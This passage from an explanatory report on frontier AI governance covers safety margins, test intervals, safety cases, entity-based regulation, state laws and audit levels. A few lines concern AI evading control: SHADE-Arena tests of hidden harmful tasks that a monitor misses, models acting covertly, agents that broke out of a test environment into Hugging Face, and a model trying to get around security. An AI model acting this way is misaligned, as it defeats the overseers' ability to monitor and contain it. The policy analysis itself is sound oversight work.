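If a good test exists, the margin is better stated in units of the dangerous ability, such as the share of hacking tasks completed. But such scores seldom rise in a straight line, so last year's growth rate may be badly wrong. The 7 points used here are only an example, and no score on the ECI scale marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

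### Lighter tests between full assessments

Full assessments are too slow to repeat every few weeks. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to comprehensive tests every three months. Its last round under that rule finished three days late. It later extended the interval to six months, after finding that the deadlines had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

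The Code instead requires companies to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger point can be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training, a wider group of users or a new tool. The lighter tests need not meet the Code's full standard for evaluations. The company then has to test more deeply or carry out a full assessment, depending on the test results, any incidents and monitoring after release.

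The alarm level for a light test has to leave enough time for the full one. Suppose a company runs a light test every month, and each takes a week (about 0.25 months). If a model passes one test but crosses the alarm level just afterwards, the company finds out up to 1.25 months after the test it passed. A full test and its report take another two months. At 14 points a year, the model could gain

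14 × (1 + 0.25 + 2) / 12 ≈ 3.8 points

in that time. The alarm should therefore go off at least 3.8 points below the dangerous level. If the company waits until the light test reaches the dangerous level itself, the full results will arrive months too late.

An alarm based on the ECI could still miss a jump in hacking ability. For each serious risk, the monthly set should therefore include at least a few difficult tasks that the current model fails, with partial credit for progress.

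### Safety margins in company frameworks

Anthropic's 2023 policy expressed its margin as a number. Tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the dangerous level even if training scaled up sixfold in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The policy required new tests after a fourfold increase, which would leave a factor of

6 / 4 = 1.5

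to spare at the start of the next test. This is the same reasoning as in the interval formula, but measured in training instead of months.

In 2024 the company dropped the sixfold margin and replaced it with informal estimates of what further training might bring. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its methods could not make such predictions confidently. The admission was honest, and a precise number based on a bad prediction gives false comfort. But an informal estimate is much harder for an outsider to check, and it doesn't clearly show when the margin has run out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the 2026 version.

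The Code doesn't give a figure either. It requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and lists what the company must take into account:

- how much the model's abilities may improve after the assessment;
- how far tests may have underestimated them, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- whether people might get around the safeguards, or switch them off.

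The company has to describe the margin in its Model Report. The AI Office could make these margins comparable by asking companies to report each part of the margin separately. Past errors would be especially useful. If a company's last three assessments each underestimated a model's hacking score by about 10 percentage points, a margin of 5 points on the next assessment would need a very good explanation.

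### Forecasts of the next risk tier

Margins allow for growth that nobody has measured yet, and forecasts give a company time to prepare for it. Under the Code, a company divides each serious risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what models can do. For each risk, it must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

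A joint forecast could be more accurate than a single company's, because each developer knows things about its own training that the others don't. But it could also hide disagreement: if one company expects the next tier in three months and four others expect it in two years, the median is two years, even though the first company may be ahead. The AI Office therefore needs the individual estimates as well as the combined one.

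The forecast should affect what a developer does before a test confirms the danger. Suppose a developer estimates a 30% chance of reaching the next tier within four months, and stronger safeguards would take five months to build. Even if work starts today, there is at least a 30% chance that a model will reach that tier before the safeguards are ready. The chance is higher if the developer waits for a test result first. The Code supports early action, because a developer must also respond when it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. It must make sure the risks are and will remain acceptable before it proceeds with developing, selling or using the model.

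Forecasts also go out of date. They are part of the company's safety framework, which the company must keep current but must fully assess only once a year unless something undermines it. A forecast made just before progress speeds up could therefore mislead the AI Office for months. A company should revise its forecast whenever a new model exceeds it, and keep the old versions so that the AI Office can see how often the forecasts were wrong and in which direction.

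### Safety cases tied to monitored indicators

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The argument breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, each supported by its own evidence. To keep the case up to date, the developer links each claim to something it can monitor and decides in advance which result would put the claim in doubt.

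Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, comes close to this. Its section on sabotage lists 13 claims on which the conclusion depends, with examples of what would undermine each one. Five of them show how varied the indicators can be:

| Claim | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit | A newly fine-tuned model enters broad use, even inside the company |
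| The audit methods still work on the model | Its reasoning improves by at least three months' progress at the early-2025 pace |
| Outside safeguards can still stop the model | It scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into its behaviour in a risky setting |
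| Progress is gradual | Reinforcement learning uses at least five times as many practice episodes, or pretraining brings gains equal to five times the computing power |

When a trigger goes off, the company can renew only the evidence that the change has affected. For example, if a new model is built on the same base as Opus 4.6 with similar training, Anthropic suggests that a lighter audit might consist of an automated audit, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena.

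Claims that support many others need the closest monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, the August report acknowledges that many of its arguments would fail if the models were very good at reasoning or acting covertly. An indicator based on reading the model's reasoning would be least reliable in that case. The company therefore needs at least one indicator that doesn't depend on what the model reveals, such as a search of the company's computer records for unauthorized actions.

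Indicators should also change before harm occurs. METR recommended that Anthropic report more evidence that could give early warning of progress in automated research, and improve its staff surveys with larger samples and more detailed answers. A survey could show that a model has already taken over much of the company's research, but by then the company would have little time to respond.

### Writing an expiry condition

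The 13 claims gave readers of the February report a way to tell when it no longer applied. In the update on Mythos Preview six weeks later, Anthropic wrote only that it was likely to redo the analysis for new training runs that could "plausibly change our overall risk assessment". That gives the company room for judgment, but an outsider can't use it to tell whether the analysis is still valid. The Code is stricter. It requires a company to state the expiry conditions in its Model Report, though not in the published summary.

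Buyers can write their own. Suppose the bank begins a full test of its customer-service agent on 5 December 2026 and uses the four-month interval from the first example. Its record of the result could include these terms:

- The result covers only the tested version, with the same instructions, tools and filters.
- A new test must start by 5 April 2027. The old result lapses on 5 June, whether or not the new one has arrived.
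- A new test must start earlier if the provider changes the model, the bank gives the agent a new tool, or a serious leak involves this agent or a similar one.
- A new test must also start if more than 25% of attempts succeed in a monthly check and again in the immediate repeat.
- If the result lapses, the agent may answer only questions that don't require access to customers' accounts.

The last term gives the others force. Without it, the bank could miss every deadline and the agent would carry on as before.

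## Overseeing the developer instead of each model

Test results, triggers and expiry conditions apply to a particular model, so overseers have to repeat much of their work at each major release. Evidence about the developer can stay valid longer. A developer that guards its weights well in March will probably still do so in May, even if it has replaced its best model. This is one reason to make the developer the main object of oversight, as some scholars propose and several American states have partly done.

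### Why thresholds for models go out of date

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, whatever models they happen to be selling. Their argument starts from SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that point. The figure was a rough way to pick out the next generation of leading models, and it has several weaknesses:

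- A small model can be very capable. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 and the much smaller o1-mini. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.
- The same model often does better when it has more time to think, and a count of training operations leaves this out.
- Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually takes in ordinary models. California's legislators tried to prevent this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.
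- Developers and regulators can disagree about what to count, for example when one model generates the training data for another or when a failed training run has to restart.

A regulator could keep updating the number, but it would become a worse guide to danger if progress came from something other than larger training runs. The law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking for such abilities. That is a serious problem when most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests.

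Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A spy could steal a training method, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or a company could quietly abolish an internal check. Rules about the properties of models would not prevent any of these.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A manufacturer seldom does anything that makes a drug riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. The comparison suits companies that serve models from their own computers, but it suits open-weight models less well because a developer's later conduct has little effect on files that people have already downloaded.

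### Which companies the law would cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending threshold with one for models.

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, takes the combined approach. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Three invented companies show how the two triggers differ:

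| | Research spending | Revenue | Largest training run | Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | $8 billion | $20 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered as a large developer |
| New laboratory with no product | $1.5 billion | None | 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Basic duties only |
| Small, efficient laboratory | $80 million | $30 million | 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |

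The new laboratory would have to report serious incidents in California, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A spending trigger would therefore work better than a revenue trigger for a company that builds powerful models before it sells anything, though neither would cover the small laboratory.

SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which addresses one criticism of older thresholds. It also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

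### What a covered company would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without settling on a set. The lightest would require a company to disclose its riskiest activities. A stricter law could require a plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for especially risky decisions. Under the strictest option, AI laboratories could need licences and undergo constant inspections, as nuclear plants do.

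The benefit of overseeing the developer is clearest in disclosure. A law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new", even though developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and add tools to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company regularly report any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any model it is training, storing or offering. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

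This would avoid arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. The company would still have to judge which gains were large enough to disclose, as it does under the EU Code, so arguments about that would continue.

### Which duties depend on test results

An overseer can sort a developer's duties by asking whether a finding would change if the company replaced its model but kept the same people, computers and procedures.

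| Duty | Main evidence | Dependence on results for one model | After a new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect staff who report dangers | Policies, complaint records, interviews | Very low | The finding stands |
| Respond to incidents | Logs, drills, past response times | Low | It stands if the same team and monitoring cover the new model |
| Secure weights and research secrets | Attempted break-ins by testers, access records | Low | It mostly stands, unless the new model is much better at hacking |
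| Record decisions | Release checklists, approvals | Low | Old records show the company's habits; the new release needs its own |
| Maintain safeguards | Attacks on filters, monitoring data | High | Retest with the new model |
| Support claims about dangerous abilities | Capability tests, human trials | Very high | Test again or justify a comparison |

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten topics. Evidence about five of them (the use of standards, updates to the framework, cybersecurity, incident response and internal governance) should mostly remain valid when the developer releases a new model. Evidence about the other five is less likely to remain valid, because those topics involve assessing what models can do or acting on the results.

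Even a duty near the top of the table can depend on the model in an extreme case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's test environment. Controls that contain a weaker model may fail to contain a stronger one, so a big rise in hacking ability is a reason to check the company's security again.

### Auditing the whole company

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues propose that independent auditors assess each developer as a whole. The auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The co-authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan, and staff of METR and Apollo Research. Both organisations assess AI models, so some of the co-authors have a professional interest in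 more auditing.

Their main reason for auditing the whole company is that an accurate audit of one system can mislead people about the rest. A company with a well-protected public chatbot may also run an internal version that has fewer limits and wider permissions, or it may secure its customer interface but leave its stored weights poorly guarded. The auditors would therefore examine models and their safeguards, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Records of computing use matter because large unexplained use may point to an undeclared model.

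Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Length | Access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system; limited internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
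| AAL-2 | Months | Safety records, samples of training logs, staff interviews, models without safeguards | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of results | Faults in areas not sampled; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, people and safety decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
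| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and inspections at short notice as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced of them. When they wrote, only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if investment began soon. A buyer who hears that a developer has "passed an audit" should ask which level, because an AAL-1 auditor takes much of what the company says on trust.

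Giving auditors deep access creates a risk that model weights or trade secrets will leak. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, as teams do when they inspect a company before a merger. The same arrangements should keep the developer from seeing the auditors' test questions, because it could train its next model on them.

The cost estimates are loose, but they suggest that auditing each model separately is no bargain. At OpenAI's recent pace of about 6.5 main models a year, an AAL-1 audit of each would cost

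6.5 × $300,000 to 6.5 × $600,000 ≈ $2.0 million to $3.9 million a year.

That is similar to the estimate for continuous oversight of the entire company, which would reveal much more once it becomes feasible.

### When a model comes out during the audit

At one release every 56 days, about two new main models would come out during a four-month audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check governance and safety culture once or twice a year, releases and incidents as they happen, and the behaviour of live systems continuously and automatically. Auditors would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse, or at least carry a warning, when one of them no longer held.

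They don't give a separate procedure for a model released halfway through, but their rules imply something like this:

1. The company tells the auditor in advance what it will change.
2. The auditor compares the change with the conditions attached to each draft finding, such as the model version, the safeguards and the way customers get access.
3. The auditor suspends the findings that the change affects and keeps the rest.
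4. The auditor reviews the release itself. Did the company run the tests its procedure requires, who approved the launch, and do customers get the same safeguards that the company tested?
5. The report states whether it covers the new model, and gives the reason if it does not.

An auditor who extended the audit for every release might never finish. Setting a closing date for the main report and covering later models in short supplements would be more practical. Readers could also learn quickly from the supplements which old findings to stop using.

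### What developers must do now

The state laws contain some of these duties, but they differ in important ways. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares Illinois with the two earlier states:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the Senate's version |
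| Specific protections for staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 |

In California, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The company writes the framework itself and can weaken it, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The law is therefore better at enforcing companies' current commitments than at ensuring those commitments are adequate.

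SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers quarterly. The text of SB 53 contains all of these steps, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois process as going further than California's. California's special protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who came across a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

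The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones. The auditor must describe any material failure to comply and assess whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. The lead auditor must sign the results.

Laws requiring audits have been hard to pass elsewhere. According to CSIS, New York legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text.

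The White House accord has brought voluntary commitments with much earlier dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to do:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
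| Announce which technical safety controls it plans to introduce, and when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt internal minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. If all six companies meet the December deadline, an overseer will know in January that each has an auditor, but may not know what the auditor will examine or when anyone will see the results. The overseer should first ask each company who the auditor is, what the audit will cover, when it will close, what access the auditor will have, and whether the company will publish the findings.

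The accord also calls for protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These protections are directly relevant to incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, and an auditor could examine them without waiting for the next model.

### Careful companies can still release dangerous models

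A developer can keep excellent records, protect its staff and follow every step of its framework, and still release a model that is far more dangerous than its tests suggested. An auditor who checks only compliance might find nothing wrong. The risk is greater when the developer chose the tests and thresholds itself.

Defenders of developer-level oversight can reply that it allows testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some requirements about models within a broader set of duties, and even AAL-1 includes tests for dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods instead of just confirming the company's results. This reply is good for audits like these but weak for the Illinois audit, which could be clean without any new tests. An overseer should treat a company audit as evidence that the developer is likely to find and handle problems, and look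 elsewhere for evidence that a particular model has no problems.

### Company practice changes too

Procedures change more slowly than models, but they do change. Anthropic, for example, has revised its thresholds. An eleven-month gap like the one in its biological-weapons filters could open and close between two yearly audits. A safety team may also lose its best people while the written policy stays the same.

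Continuous monitoring can catch a filter that someone has switched off, but it is much less likely to reveal that managers have started to ignore warnings. To learn that, the overseer depends on interviews and on employees who are willing to speak. Weak protections for staff therefore make every other finding about the company go out of date faster, which makes New York's lack of specific protections a bigger gap than it may seem.

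### Small developers and open weights

A law that covers only large companies will miss a small one that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a similar point and say they have no very good answer. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they warn that strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty.

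A large developer could try to look small by splitting its research between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. SB 53 does this by including affiliates in its revenue test.

Overseeing the largest developers can also warn regulators about dangers that other developers' models may later pose. A regulator who learns of a new danger at a leading laboratory may have a few months to prepare tests and defences before a cheaper model reaches the same level, as Zhipu's model did after Mythos Preview. The warning is useful only if the laboratory reports the danger promptly, and it gives no protection if a small developer reaches that level first.

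### Auditors who need their clients

Companies usually pay their auditors, who may hope to be hired again. The Illinois Senate's version forbids fees that depend on the result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Brundage and colleagues think a rule about fees is not enough, because a critical auditor could still lose the next contract. They recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, public disclosure of financial ties, and a body that inspects the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States.

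Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor would find it hard to stay below that limit. If a firm worked only for the six companies in the accord and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 17% of its revenue. The firm would need other customers, or the limit would have to be higher.

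Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. Under the Illinois law and the accord, the developer still hires its own auditor. A shared fund, with a public body choosing the auditor, would remove much of the incentive to please the client. But the public body would then have to choose well, which is difficult while so few people have the necessary skills.

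### A new model the day after a clean audit

In this invented example, a developer completes a four-month AAL-2 audit on 1 March. The auditors tested model A and found no serious faults in it or in the company. On 2 March the developer releases model B, and a regulator has to decide how much of the auditors' report still applies.

| The regulator can still conclude | The regulator does not yet know |
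|---|---|
| The company secured its weights well in the areas the auditors sampled | Whether that security would hold if someone used model B to attack it, or if model B itself tried to get around it |
| It had a working incident team | Whether the team can recognise the new model's failures |
| It followed its release procedure for model A | Whether it did the same for model B |
| Staff had a way to report dangers | Whether anyone objected to the new release |
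| Model A's test results are true of model A | What model B can do, and whether the old safeguards work on it |

Some of these gaps may be easy to fill. Model B almost certainly existed while the auditors were still working, so the regulator should ask whether they saw its test results or the records of the decision to release it. If they did, they may be able to issue a supplement within days. If the company kept model B from them, that is important evidence of how it treats its auditors.

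The regulator should start with the new test whose result could overturn the most old findings. In this case, that is a test of model B's hacking ability, run without its safeguards and with credit for partial progress. A large improvement over model A would cast doubt on the earlier findings about the company's security, test environments and monitoring, as well as on the earlier claim about what its models can do. If that happens, the regulator should have the auditors repeat those security checks before relying on them. If model B is no better at hacking than model A, within a margin set in advance, the security findings can stand for now, and the regulator can move on to biological risks and the safeguards.

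A bank that uses the developer's customer-service agent should first test whether model B reveals account details more often than model A did, because neither the company audit nor the regulator's hacking test will measure that.
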